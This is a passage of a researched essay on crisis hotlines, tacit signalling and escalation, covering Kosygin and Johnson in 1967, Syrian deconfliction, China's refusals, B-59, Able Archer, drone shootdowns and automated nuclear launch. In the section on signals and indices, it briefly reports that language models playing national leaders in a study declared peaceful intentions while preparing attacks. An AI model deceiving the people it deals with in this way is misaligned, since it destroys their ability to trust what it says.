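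Military teams that include translators staff the American end of the hotline at the Pentagon around the clock. They exchange test messages with Moscow but do not negotiate. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (Federation of American Scientists, 1963) requires each government to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The United States wanted to keep the link mainly for emergencies moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy.

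Even a leader's message may not be very personal. Simon and Simon think the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, probably drafted most or all of the messages that Premier Alexei Kosygin sent in 1967. A message drafted by a committee does little to help leaders get to know each other, but it does commit the government.

Later hotlines connect people at several levels. The examples below draw on Miller and on the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* (2024).

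| Level | Who speaks | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Heads of government, through their staffs | US-Soviet link, 1963; US-China line, 1998 | Every use is a political decision |
| Defence ministries | Ministers or top generals | US-China defence telephone link, 2008 | The minister may lack authority |
| Theatre commands | Commanders of all forces in a region | US and Chinese commanders' call, September 2024 | China has no standing line of this kind |
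| Local deconfliction | Duty officers or brigade commanders | US-Russian line over Syria; India-China border lines | Officers can settle only what they control |

Deconfliction means keeping two forces out of each other's way. India and Pakistan also have a hotline between their directors general of military operations, the generals who run each army's operations.

To use the US-China defence hotline, one capital asks the other for a joint call, and the other has 48 hours or more to reply, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). The two sides can talk immediately if both want to. The only Chinese hotlines the Jamestown Foundation found that work without the 48-hour procedure are those between brigades and battalions on the Indian border.

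### Kosygin and Johnson in June 1967

The US-Soviet hotline was first seriously used during the Six-Day War, when Israel, backed by the United States, fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Soviet Union was arming Egypt and Syria. Until then, Washington and Moscow had exchanged only New Year greetings on the line, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*. When a message from Soviet premier Kosygin arrived on the morning of 5 June, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara learned that the American terminal was in his own building and had the line extended to the White House.

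Over six days Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages. Simon and Simon examined each message and found that the Soviet leaders used the link for several purposes, only some of which its planners had intended.

Moscow did not use the hotline in the three weeks before the war, as the crisis worsened. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials had prepared Kosygin's first message in advance, to buy time while their allies fought. Kosygin had inspected the machine beforehand and said he might need it soon. His message mentioned fighting only between Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been in the war for hours.

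On 6 June Johnson used the link to correct an error in Soviet media, which were reporting that American aircraft had joined the Israeli attack. American diplomats had complained to little effect. Johnson wrote to Kosygin that "you know where our carriers are". Soviet commanders asked the crews of their ships in the Mediterranean, who reported no American aircraft in the fighting against Egypt, and Soviet media stopped making the charge. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, so American diplomats went on rebutting a claim that Moscow had already dropped.

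The hotline's clearest success came on 8 June. Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast, and two American carriers received orders to launch armed aircraft. Soviet officers watching them fly towards Egypt could easily have thought the United States was entering the war. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft were going only to investigate. A State Department record in the Jewish Virtual Library shows that Kosygin acknowledged the message and passed it to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser.

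The message did not mention that the carriers had orders to defend the ship, which the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* documents, though the pilots also had to stay clear of land. Johnson had never met Kosygin, so personal acquaintance could not make up for how easily a leader can send a false reassurance. Kosygin could still accept this one because Soviet ships were watching the American fleet and would soon have seen whether the aircraft turned towards Egypt.

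Two days later, as Israel advanced into Syria, Kosygin warned over the hotline that unless Israel stopped, the Soviet Union would take necessary actions, "including military". Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller concludes that at this moment the hotline intensified the crisis.

That seems fair, though Kosygin would probably have sent the threat some other way, and the same link then helped to limit the damage. The two leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours. Johnson made no threat in reply, and told Kosygin that Israel had accepted a ceasefire and did not intend to occupy Damascus. Washington no longer had an embassy in Syria, so he also asked Kosygin to contact the Syrians, and Kosygin did. The fighting stopped partly because Israel had taken the ground it wanted.

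Simon and Simon also found that the hotline could be faster than other diplomatic channels. On 10 June a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington had instructions to find out informally how the Americans would respond if Soviet forces intervened. He got his answer over lunch, after the leaders had finished their exchange that morning. If the exchange had gone badly, the Politburo would have decided without his answer.

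When Johnson and Kosygin met two weeks after the war, Johnson said that by using the hotline they had "managed to alleviate the situation". Later American leaders also used it to put pressure on Moscow. Henry Kissinger wrote that he sent a hotline message during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan "to keep up the pressure", and Jimmy Carter claimed he sent his toughest message as president over the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

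### Lines between soldiers

In October 2015, weeks after Russia began bombing in Syria, American and Russian officers agreed on a hotline to keep their aircraft apart. By 2017 they were using it as often as ten or twelve times a day, according to press reports that Miller cites. The two air forces operated over the same country for years without a known air battle between them. The hotline probably helped, because its purpose was narrow and neither government wanted such a battle.

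Regular use of a hotline lets officers get to know each other, which may help them believe what they hear, but it can also delay an urgent message if the caller waits for a familiar contact. On 17 September 2016 American-led aircraft bombed Syrian government troops whom they had mistaken for Islamic State fighters. A Russian officer called the hotline to stop the attack, but his usual American contact was away from his desk, and the Russian chose to wait for him rather than give the message to whoever had answered. According to the US military's investigation, the delay lasted 27 minutes, and the coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes in that time.

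On the night of 7 February 2018, the hotline worked but did not prevent a battle. Several hundred fighters on the Syrian government's side, including Russians working for the private military company Wagner, advanced on a position near Khasham where American troops were based with their Syrian partners. American officers called the Russian command before and during the attack. The Russians said the attackers were not theirs, and American aircraft and artillery then killed about 100 of them, by an early US estimate. The number of Russian dead remains disputed.

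Whether the line failed depends on its purpose. It didn't save the attackers, because the Russian officers on it either did not control them or would not admit to controlling them. But it kept the two governments from fighting each other, because the denial allowed American commanders to fire on Russians without attacking the Russian state, and Moscow let the matter pass.

India and Pakistan have had the opposite problem, a working hotline that went unused when it was needed. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu. India did not warn Pakistan over the military hotline. Pakistan's military described the flight publicly the next day, but India did not admit the accident until 11 March, when it blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. It later dismissed three air force officers.

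A call within minutes would have been a textbook use of a hotline, since India had information that Pakistan badly needed and no reason to want Pakistan misinformed. It has never become clear why nobody called. The officers involved may not have understood what had happened, or may not have wanted to admit it to an adversary before telling their own superiors. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

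Three years later the same line helped end four days of missile and drone attacks. The fighting began on 7 May 2025, when India struck targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India's director general of military operations, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said he had tried to reach his Pakistani counterpart after the first strikes, but the Pakistani side had brusquely turned him down. On the afternoon of 10 May the Pakistani director called him, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Indian time.

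The telephone line and the two generals' posts were the same on both days, but by the 10th both sides could claim some success and American officials had been pressing them to stop. President Trump announced the ceasefire, while India insisted that the two armies had arranged it directly. Either way, the generals mostly settled the details of a decision their governments had already made. That was still useful, because armies that want to stop fighting need to agree on a time. Within hours each side accused the other of violations, and the generals spoke again on 12 May.

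### Why Beijing declines to answer

China has more hotline agreements than most countries but has frequently refused to use them. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, President Jiang Zemin would not take Bill Clinton's calls for several days (Freeman and McFarland, 2026, *Seatbelts for Speeders*). On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island, killing the Chinese pilot. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, waited 12 hours for China's foreign ministry to respond. Prueher, a retired admiral, had dealt with senior Chinese officers when he commanded US forces in the Pacific, but that did not get him a faster answer.

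Calls to the Chinese military still went unanswered after the 2008 defence link was set up. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser at the Pentagon, told Fortune that when the Americans called, "No one answered. It just rang." The two militaries spoke roughly 24 hours later. During Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, neither Milley nor the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, could reach a Chinese counterpart. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, who declined.

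China's defence ministry spokesman publicly said the ministry refused the call because the shootdown was "irresponsible and severely wrongful" and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation (Mo, 2023, *China rejects US call for phone talks*, in the state-run China Daily). On this view, China grants calls to countries that behave properly, and refusing one is a way to show anger without moving any ships.

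Beijing also worries that working hotlines would encourage US ships and aircraft to patrol close to China's coast, as they already do, by making the patrols less risky for the people who order them. Freeman and McFarland call this the problem of "seatbelts for speeders". In 2021, when Austin was seeking contact with Chinese military leaders, a Chinese spokesman replied that Washington should not ask for a hotline "while it keeps boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific" (Carnegie Endowment, 2021).

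The argument is coherent, and an example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose the United States flies 100 patrols a year near China, and one in 50 leads to a collision or similar incident. With no working hotline, 10% of those incidents grow into a serious clash, or one clash every five years. A good hotline cuts that share to 5%. If the United States then feels safer and flies 150 patrols, there will be three incidents a year and one clash about every seven years. An American official who counts clashes would see this as an improvement, even though a Chinese official who counts patrols would see 50 more a year. The hotline would make clashes more frequent only if the number of patrols more than doubled.

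The United States replies in part that its patrols take place in international waters and airspace and would be lawful with or without a hotline. Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for the region, told senators in February 2023 that the lack of crisis contact was "really dangerous", and accused China of closing and reopening vital channels to show displeasure or pleasure.

There is some evidence for the American view. US patrols continued while the channels were shut. In June 2023, with high-level military talks still suspended, the US destroyer *Chung-Hoon* sailed through the Taiwan Strait and a Chinese warship cut across its path. If hotlines gave the Americans the confidence to patrol, patrols should have declined when Beijing stopped answering. However, about a year of silence is a short test, and Washington may have kept patrolling partly to show that silence would not stop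 it.

Some calls get no real reply less because of strategy than because the people who pick up lack the authority to respond. David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 link for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff would answer test calls and accept holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, they promised to call back once their leaders were ready, but never did. Freeman and McFarland explain that the leadership has to agree on a response before anyone speaks to the Americans, which can take days, and that a junior official who spoke first could face charges of foreign influence. Calling the defence minister may not help much either. The Jamestown Foundation pointed out in 2024 that the minister at the time did not sit on the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

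Beijing did answer in October 2020, when it feared an American attack and Milley called Li. The Jamestown Foundation infers from this pattern that China talks when it fears escalation and stays silent when it does not. If so, an unanswered call is mildly good news. The rule fits the 2020 and 2023 cases, but relying on it would be dangerous, because a government preparing a surprise attack might also stay silent. It also leaves Beijing as the only judge of when a crisis is serious, and Beijing could be wrong.

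Some remedies work around these habits. In the early 1970s, before direct communication began, China often sent messages through third parties, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Improving Nuclear Hotlines* (2024). Freeman and McFarland credit unofficial meetings with part of the success in 2020, since participants passed Chinese fears on to the Pentagon. They also favour a text line, an idea from the researcher Christian Ruhl, on which a junior officer could confirm that a message had arrived without replying to it. Washington would then know that someone had read the message, and Chinese leaders would still have days to deliberate.

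A new agreement alone would not change much. In November 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced after meeting his Chinese counterpart that the two countries would set up military channels. Freeman and McFarland describe this announcement as a longstanding ritual. The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported that the two governments were still discussing better channels in September 2026. A memorandum from that year also covers military crisis communication.

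### How good is the evidence?

Supporters of hotlines are fairly confident that they work. In *To the Point of Failure* (2022), the Institute for Security and Technology says that hotlines between leaders have a track record of reducing nuclear risks. In 1983 Caspar Weinberger, then the US defence secretary, called the link to Moscow "invaluable in major crises".

The research behind such statements is thin. Simon and Simon wrote in 2017 that no scholar had yet examined the hotline's role in any crisis, and that only the messages from the Six-Day War were readily available. They counted 11 known episodes in which either superpower used the link during the Cold War. Since then Miller, Freeman and McFarland, and the Jamestown Foundation have collected many more cases from many countries, but these cases can't show what would have happened without a hotline.

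Selection bias distorts these cases too, in both directions. Leaders who already want to avoid war are the most likely to pick up the phone, so hotlines look effective in crises that were going to end peacefully. Leaders also turn to hotlines in the worst crises, which makes the lines look ineffective. When a call between two duty officers prevents a collision, usually nobody outside the two commands hears about it, while a refused call between ministers makes the news. The Syrian line's ten or twelve calls a day may have done more good than all of Kosygin's messages, but there is almost no public record of what the officers said.

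Miller seems about right to call the hotline an insurance policy, worth having because it costs so little, while accepting that leaders can also use it to threaten or deceive. He also quotes a warning from the research institute Chatham House that hotlines work only if each side trusts that the other wants to resolve the crisis. This requires less than a personal tie. Johnson and Kosygin did not need to like each other, but each had to believe that the other would rather avoid a war between their countries.

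### What automation changes

Software did not cause the failures in this record. People were in full charge when Wei declined Austin's call and when India took two days to explain its missile, so keeping AI out of command posts would not have made either government talk sooner.

These failures were survivable partly because events moved slowly. Prueher waited 12 hours, the Pentagon waited about 24 hours in 2009, and Pakistan waited two days in 2022. Nobody escalated during those waits. A 48-hour window for returning a call would be useless against systems that respond within minutes.

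Automation could also make the answer that Russian officers gave at Khasham, "those are not our people," less believable. A state can plausibly say this about hired fighters, but much less plausibly about its own autonomous aircraft, even if a fault has sent them off course and surprised their commander. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* raises the related concern that autonomous systems could erode the deniability that once let great powers hold back the smaller forces they sponsored.

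Software could help with the mechanical parts of a hotline. It can translate quickly, and it might have helped India's air force learn sooner where its missile had gone. But it can't give a Chinese duty officer permission to speak, which is what has most often been missing. As synthetic voices make phone calls easier to fake, the older method of sending text between two fixed, encrypted terminals looks better than it did, provided that someone at the other end is allowed to reply.

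## How do forces signal restraint without talking, and what changes when no crew is aboard?

When a call goes unanswered, commanders still draw conclusions from what the other side's ships, aircraft and missiles do. Some wars have stayed limited largely because of this. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling tried to explain how two opponents can arrive at the same limit when they can't or won't discuss it.

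Schelling asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not arrange it beforehand. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He also asked 42 people to call heads or tails, telling them they would win only if a partner made the same call, and 36 said heads. Heads has no advantage except that people expect others to pick it. He called such a choice a focal point.

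Enemies want different outcomes, but an army may accept a limit it dislikes if it can't think of another that the enemy would also respect. Schelling used this to explain why armies did not use poison gas on each other in the Second World War. Both sides could arrive at "no gas" without talking, while "a little gas" would have required them to negotiate how much, where and against whom.

### The river and the coast in Korea

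After China entered the Korean War in late 1950, American aircraft bombed up to the Yalu River, the border with China, but rarely attacked the Chinese airfields just beyond it. Chinese and North Korean forces did not attack the American bases in Japan. Soviet pilots secretly flew fighters for the communist side, with orders to stay away from the front and the sea to avoid capture. American officials knew about them but kept quiet.

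The two sides never signed an agreement on these limits. A river and a coastline are on every map, and a pilot usually knows when he has crossed one. A rule allowing bombing up to 50 miles inside China would have raised the question of why not 60.

Each side also had its own reasons for staying inside these limits. President Truman feared a war with the Soviet Union, his allies objected to attacks on China, and the Chinese air force could not have done much damage in Japan. Focal points seem to explain where the limits were better than why each side wanted them.

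An earlier line in the same war, the 38th parallel between North and South Korea, had failed even though it was just as easy to find on a map. In October 1950 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed it. Washington took this for a bluff, the troops crossed, and within weeks they were fighting the Chinese army.

### Signals and indices

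In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or action whose meaning rests on an understanding between the two sides, such as a promise to keep the fleet in port. A liar can send one as easily as an honest government can, as the language models playing national leaders did in *AI Arms and Influence* when they declared peaceful intentions while preparing attacks. An index is an action or fact, such as empty fuel tanks, that observers believe to be tied to what a government can do or means to do, which makes it hard to fake.

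Jervis's indices overlap with Fearon's costly signals, but a government can give off an index without intending to or even knowing that anyone is watching. A tacit signal can be either an index or a costly signal.

Indices are more reliable evidence than signals, but a government that knows what its rival watches for can stage an index. Egypt, for example, sent some of its reservists home shortly before attacking Israel in October 1973.

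Iran's missile strike of January 2020 combined a signal with something closer to an index. On 3 January an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani, who ran Iran's operations abroad, near Baghdad airport. Five days later Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, with most of the missiles aimed at Al-Asad. Shortly after midnight, Iran had told Iraq's prime minister that its retaliation was starting and would be limited to places where American forces were. American commanders also had their own intelligence and had moved many of their people and aircraft away or into shelter.

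The missiles killed nobody, although doctors later diagnosed brain injuries in more than 100 American troops. Iran's foreign minister announced that the response was over, and Trump said that Iran appeared to be standing down.

Iran's warning was in words, but it was more believable than words alone because Iran gave up some surprise to send it. An attacker who wants to kill as many soldiers as possible has no reason to give up surprise. But Milley said at the time that he thought Iran had meant to kill Americans, and that the Americans' own precautions had saved them. The message to Baghdad also named no base. If Milley was right, Washington credited Iran with more restraint than Iran had shown, and the mistake helped both governments stop.

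The warning did not calm Iran's own air defence crews, who were expecting an American counter-attack. A few hours after the strike, one crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard.

### Depth charges over B-59

On 24 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy wrote a procedure for ordering Soviet submarines to surface. A ship would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", and the submarine was to come up heading east. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the State Department passed this to the Soviet foreign ministry, but the submarine commanders said years later that they had never received it. If so, they would not have known that the explosions were an order to surface. Captain John Peterson, who took part in the hunt, later acknowledged that the charges might have sounded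 very different to the men below.

The US Navy did not know that each of the four Soviet submarines in the area carried one nuclear torpedo. The captains had spoken instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was aboard one of the submarines, the B-59. In a 1997 talk (*Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*), he described temperatures of 50°C in the compartments, too little drinking water and men fainting at their posts. Contact with Moscow was unreliable, and the crews followed the crisis through snatches of American public radio.

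Accounts of what happened on 27 October differ. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) includes the memories of Vadim Orlov, who ran the B-59's radio-intercept team. According to Orlov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that they would blast the Americans and go down with honour, but then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

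In the version the National Security Archive (2022) favours, the worst moment came after the submarine had surfaced that night. American aircraft flew over at 20 to 30 metres with searchlights and fired cannon past the boat. Savitsky, on the conning tower, thought the war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so he could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

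None of the men behind this version saw the exchange on the tower, and its main source, Ryurik Ketov, commanded a different submarine. By 1997 Arkhipov was the only surviving witness, and he gave no hint of his own part. He was angry that the press had got hold of the story. In his telling, the searchlights blinded the captain, Savitsky, who physically could not give an order. By the time Savitsky could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing alongside the boat.

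Arkhipov admitted how close it had been. He said the captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once they were under water nobody would have asked whether the plane had fired at the submarine or around it. It seems fair to credit Arkhipov with steadying a frightened captain. The witnesses claimed less than the popular story, in which he vetoed a nuclear launch.

The Americans meant the charges and overflights as pressure short of an attack, so this was nearly a case of inadvertent escalation. Arkhipov read their signals correctly, and he had the rank to call the captain back.

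An uncrewed submarine with the same orders would have had no one aboard to overheat or panic. But while searchlights dazzled its cameras, its software would have had to distinguish cannon fire aimed at the hull from cannon fire aimed past it, then decide whether either counted as an armed attack.

### Able Archer and the alert that Perroots did not raise

In the November 1983 exercise Able Archer, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025) reproduces a British report on what was new that year, including different message formats and a simulated move from normal readiness to general alert. The Soviet Union responded by putting some air units in East Germany and Poland on alert.

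General Billy Minter, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe, asked Perroots, his intelligence chief, whether to raise their own readiness. Perroots advised him to watch and wait, because there was "insufficient evidence" for an alert.

Perroots became alarmed only later, after American intelligence had learned from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, that Moscow had feared an attack during the exercise. In January 1989, about to retire, Perroots wrote a memo asking what might have happened if he had recommended a precautionary alert.

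The memo led a presidential advisory board to investigate. Its 94-page report, based on more than 75 interviews, concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". The report called Perroots's advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed" (Insider, 2021). It stayed secret until 2015, when *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) presented it as proof that the danger had been serious.

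Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, thinks later accounts have exaggerated the danger of NATO's Able Archer exercise. In the Warsaw Pact's files, he found that the East German military had described the exercise's script in advance and said it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. Czechoslovak intelligence gave the exercise barely more than a page. Several Soviet generals said afterwards that nobody had expected a nuclear strike. One of them, Geli Batenin, explained that they were listening to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release circuits and believed they would recognise a real order.

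If Batenin was right, Soviet officers were relying on an index, and so were the Americans. In a spring 1984 estimate, US intelligence analysts reasoned that Moscow would have alerted far more than a few air units if it had really feared an attack. Eavesdropping may have done more to prevent a war in November 1983 than any message either side meant to send.

Neither body of evidence settles the matter. The East German and Czechoslovak papers record what allied officers thought, and Soviet generals did not want to appear to have panicked. Perroots wrote that the Soviet alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons, while Miles argues that the intelligence behind this claim was incomplete and does not show that anyone loaded live warheads.

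The National Security Archive cites a confidential Soviet General Staff analysis from February 1984 that said NATO's exercises had become hard to tell from preparations for a real attack. Fraise et al. (2023), in *Able Archer*, reviewed the dispute over the 1983 NATO exercise of that name and called for more research. That will be harder now that the State Department has removed 15 pages on the episode from its official history. The evidence so far better supports a nervous alert in a few Soviet units than a Kremlin about to launch.

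Some writers also blame RYaN, a Soviet project meant to use computers to predict a Western first strike. Miles replies that about a month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said RYaN was still at the research stage and the main decisions had not yet been made.

Perroots's advice looks sound whether or not Soviet commanders were frightened. If they were, an American alert would have seemed to confirm their fears, and if they were calm, he lost little by waiting. He would have been badly wrong only in the case of a real Soviet attack, which he could not rule out.

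He also made the right decision with less information than he later had. In its reply to his memo, the CIA conceded that, without better warnings from Washington, another officer in his place might have recommended an alert. But an officer who had more information, such as Gordievsky's report, might have held back because he saw that Moscow was afraid, or put his aircraft on alert because he saw that it was ready to strike.

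### Losing a machine

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone was in its airspace, which Washington denied. The World (2022) noted that the incident had many of the conditions for a wider war, since the drone was expensive and relations had worsened after Trump left the nuclear deal.

Trump approved strikes on three Iranian sites and called them off that night. He wrote the next day that he had stopped them ten minutes beforehand, after hearing that about 150 people would die, which he called "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". John Bolton, his national security adviser, thought the reversal was irrational. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

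Iran's choice of target may have helped signal restraint. An Iranian general said that a crewed American patrol aircraft had been flying near the drone Iran shot down, and that his forces had chosen not to fire on the crewed plane. Trump praised the Iranians for this. If the general was telling the truth, the difference between a drone and a crewed aircraft gave Iran a focal point, a distinction that an American president could recognise without being told.

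Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed one American contractor, and Trump responded more forcefully than he had to the loss of a $130 million drone. He ordered air strikes on the Iranian-backed militia he held responsible, and within a week he had ordered the killing of Soleimani.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether decision-makers respond with more restraint to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. He calls this idea remote-controlled restraint. No one dies when a drone is lost, so the loss should arouse less anger and less desire to cripple the attacker.

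He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to write a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbour's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was an MC-12 whose four crew members had died. The scenarios were otherwise the same.

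| Recommendation | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recovery mission into Katunia | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Diplomacy, sanctions or a show of force alone | 4 | 0 |

Players who had lost a drone made jokes, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. "We are not going to war over a Predator," said another. An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said that the gloves were off. Still, several players on the drone teams worried that inaction would invite more attacks, and one team threatened to use force the next time.

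Seven games is a small sample, and Lin-Greenberg does not claim statistical proof. But all three teams that lost a crew proposed strikes, and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three teams were going to propose strikes anyway, there was a 1 in 35 chance that they would be exactly those three.

He backed this up with a survey of 158 American officers, who chose a response on a five-step scale from no action to a limited air strike. They chose harsher responses for a crewed aircraft than for a drone even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths did not fully explain the difference.

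The players were all American and had served in the military, and nobody played their imaginary enemy, Katunia. Real cases fit the pattern loosely. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Moscow publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But losing a crew doesn't always bring retaliation. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, President Nixon sent a large naval force but did not strike.

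### What a machine fails to show

A government that shoots down a drone and suffers little for it may do it again. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders could be more likely to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected no retaliation. Harassment short of shooting carries even less risk, as when a Russian fighter hit an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023. If losing a drone is a tenth as likely to lead to air strikes as losing a crewed aircraft, the overall risk of air strikes is about the same once the other side shoots down ten times as many drones.

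He also argued, in an earlier version of the study, that drones make states use force more often but limit how far each crisis escalates. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes him as saying that they "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". Extra rungs near the bottom let leaders respond without killing anyone, but also give them more ways to act against each other.

Sending people has long been a way to show resolve. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling asked what the small American garrison in West Berlin could do against the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," he answered, and in a way that would make it impossible for Washington to stop there. Their presence was therefore evidence of American commitment. If machines replaced the soldiers, the Lin-Greenberg result suggests that an attacker could destroy all the machines and expect only a diplomatic protest.

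Amy Zegart argued in 2020 that drones can make some threats more credible, because a state that isn't losing soldiers can keep fighting for longer. A rival who hopes to outlast a tired public may take a long drone campaign seriously. Her argument seems more convincing for a long, low-level conflict than for a garrison that has to deter an invasion.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which China faced the United States and its allies with large numbers of autonomous systems. It found that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, but that allies might not see replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment. Players also signaled resolve by switching their systems to greater autonomy.

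A summary by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, describes how the two sides responded to such signals in a wargame. Japan and the United States held an exercise with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and the Chinese side only watched. China's AI system then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the American players could see no point in it.

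After the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed submarine-hunting aircraft. Japan and the United States decided this was too much and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. China answered with a mass missile attack on the allied fleet, which withdrew.

The game partly fits the idea of remote-controlled restraint. The loss of a cargo ship and several aircraft killed nobody, and the allies were slow to respond. But the allies eventually stopped holding back, as Lin-Greenberg had warned might happen after repeated losses, and killed a submarine crew. The Chinese players may have thought they were staying below the allies' threshold, when for the allies the blockade itself crossed it.

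RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when humans decide and machines are on the front line, as on the allied side in its game, and most likely when machines decide and humans are exposed, as on the Chinese side. The idea is sensible, but one game with one set of players can't test it. The allies' more cautious arrangement also left China to choose when to escalate.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes crisis games in early 2023 that randomly varied how much AI the players believed a rival was using, with no observable effect on their strategies. The results may differ from RAND's because RAND's players had to deal with the consequences of the machines' actions, while the CSIS players differed in what they knew about a rival's technology.

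Intent is also harder to judge when an aircraft has no crew. One night in September 2025, about twenty Russian drones crossed into Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland's prime minister called the incursion deliberate, Trump said it could have been a mistake, and Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland. If twenty piloted bombers had crossed the border, there would have been little room for that disagreement. A drone may cross a border because an officer sent it, because someone programmed the route badly, because jamming pushed it off course, or, if it is autonomous, because its software selected that route.

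This ambiguity can help a government that wants a way out, since it can accept the explanation that the incident was a mistake. However, Johnson points out that leaders tend to see an adversary as more centralised and more in control than it is. A leader with that bias will assume a malfunction was ordered. The same bias makes a drone's restraint hard to interpret, because a drone that turns back from a border may have been ordered back or may only be low on fuel.

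### Threats that carry themselves out

Schelling also thought that giving up control could make a threat more believable. In a game of chicken, two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees him do it. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked whether handing nuclear launch to a computer would make threats more believable in the same way.

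Respondents read about a crisis in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. The first version of his warning doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In the second, he explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO does so. In one form of this threat, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect a NATO attack. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon and said whether they would support using missiles or strike aircraft anyway.

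| Sample | More believable when automated? | Readier to back down? | More fear of an accidental launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 British citizens, September 2023 | Yes, by about 12 points | Yes | Yes, by about 13 points |
| About 1,060 British citizens, February 2024, milder wording | Yes | No clear effect | Yes |
| 117 members of the UK Parliament, October 2024 | No clear effect | Yes, slightly | No clear effect |

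The politicians are the most interesting group because they are closest to the people who would decide. They estimated nearly the same chance of nuclear use whether Putin kept control (38.5%) or the computer had it (39.1%), but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the computer had control.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The politicians may have been more cautious because they were less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology. Or they may have thought that voters would forgive them for giving way to a machine. Johnson similarly argues from theory that if the danger comes from something outside both leaders' control, the crisis is less of a contest of wills and stepping back is less humiliating.

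Making the threat explicit mattered more than automating it. In the first public sample, 35% thought Russian nuclear use was likely after the vague warning, compared with 56% after the explicit ones. Explicit threats also increased that sample's support for military spending and reduced its support for nuclear disarmament, so a government that makes them may face a better-armed opponent later.

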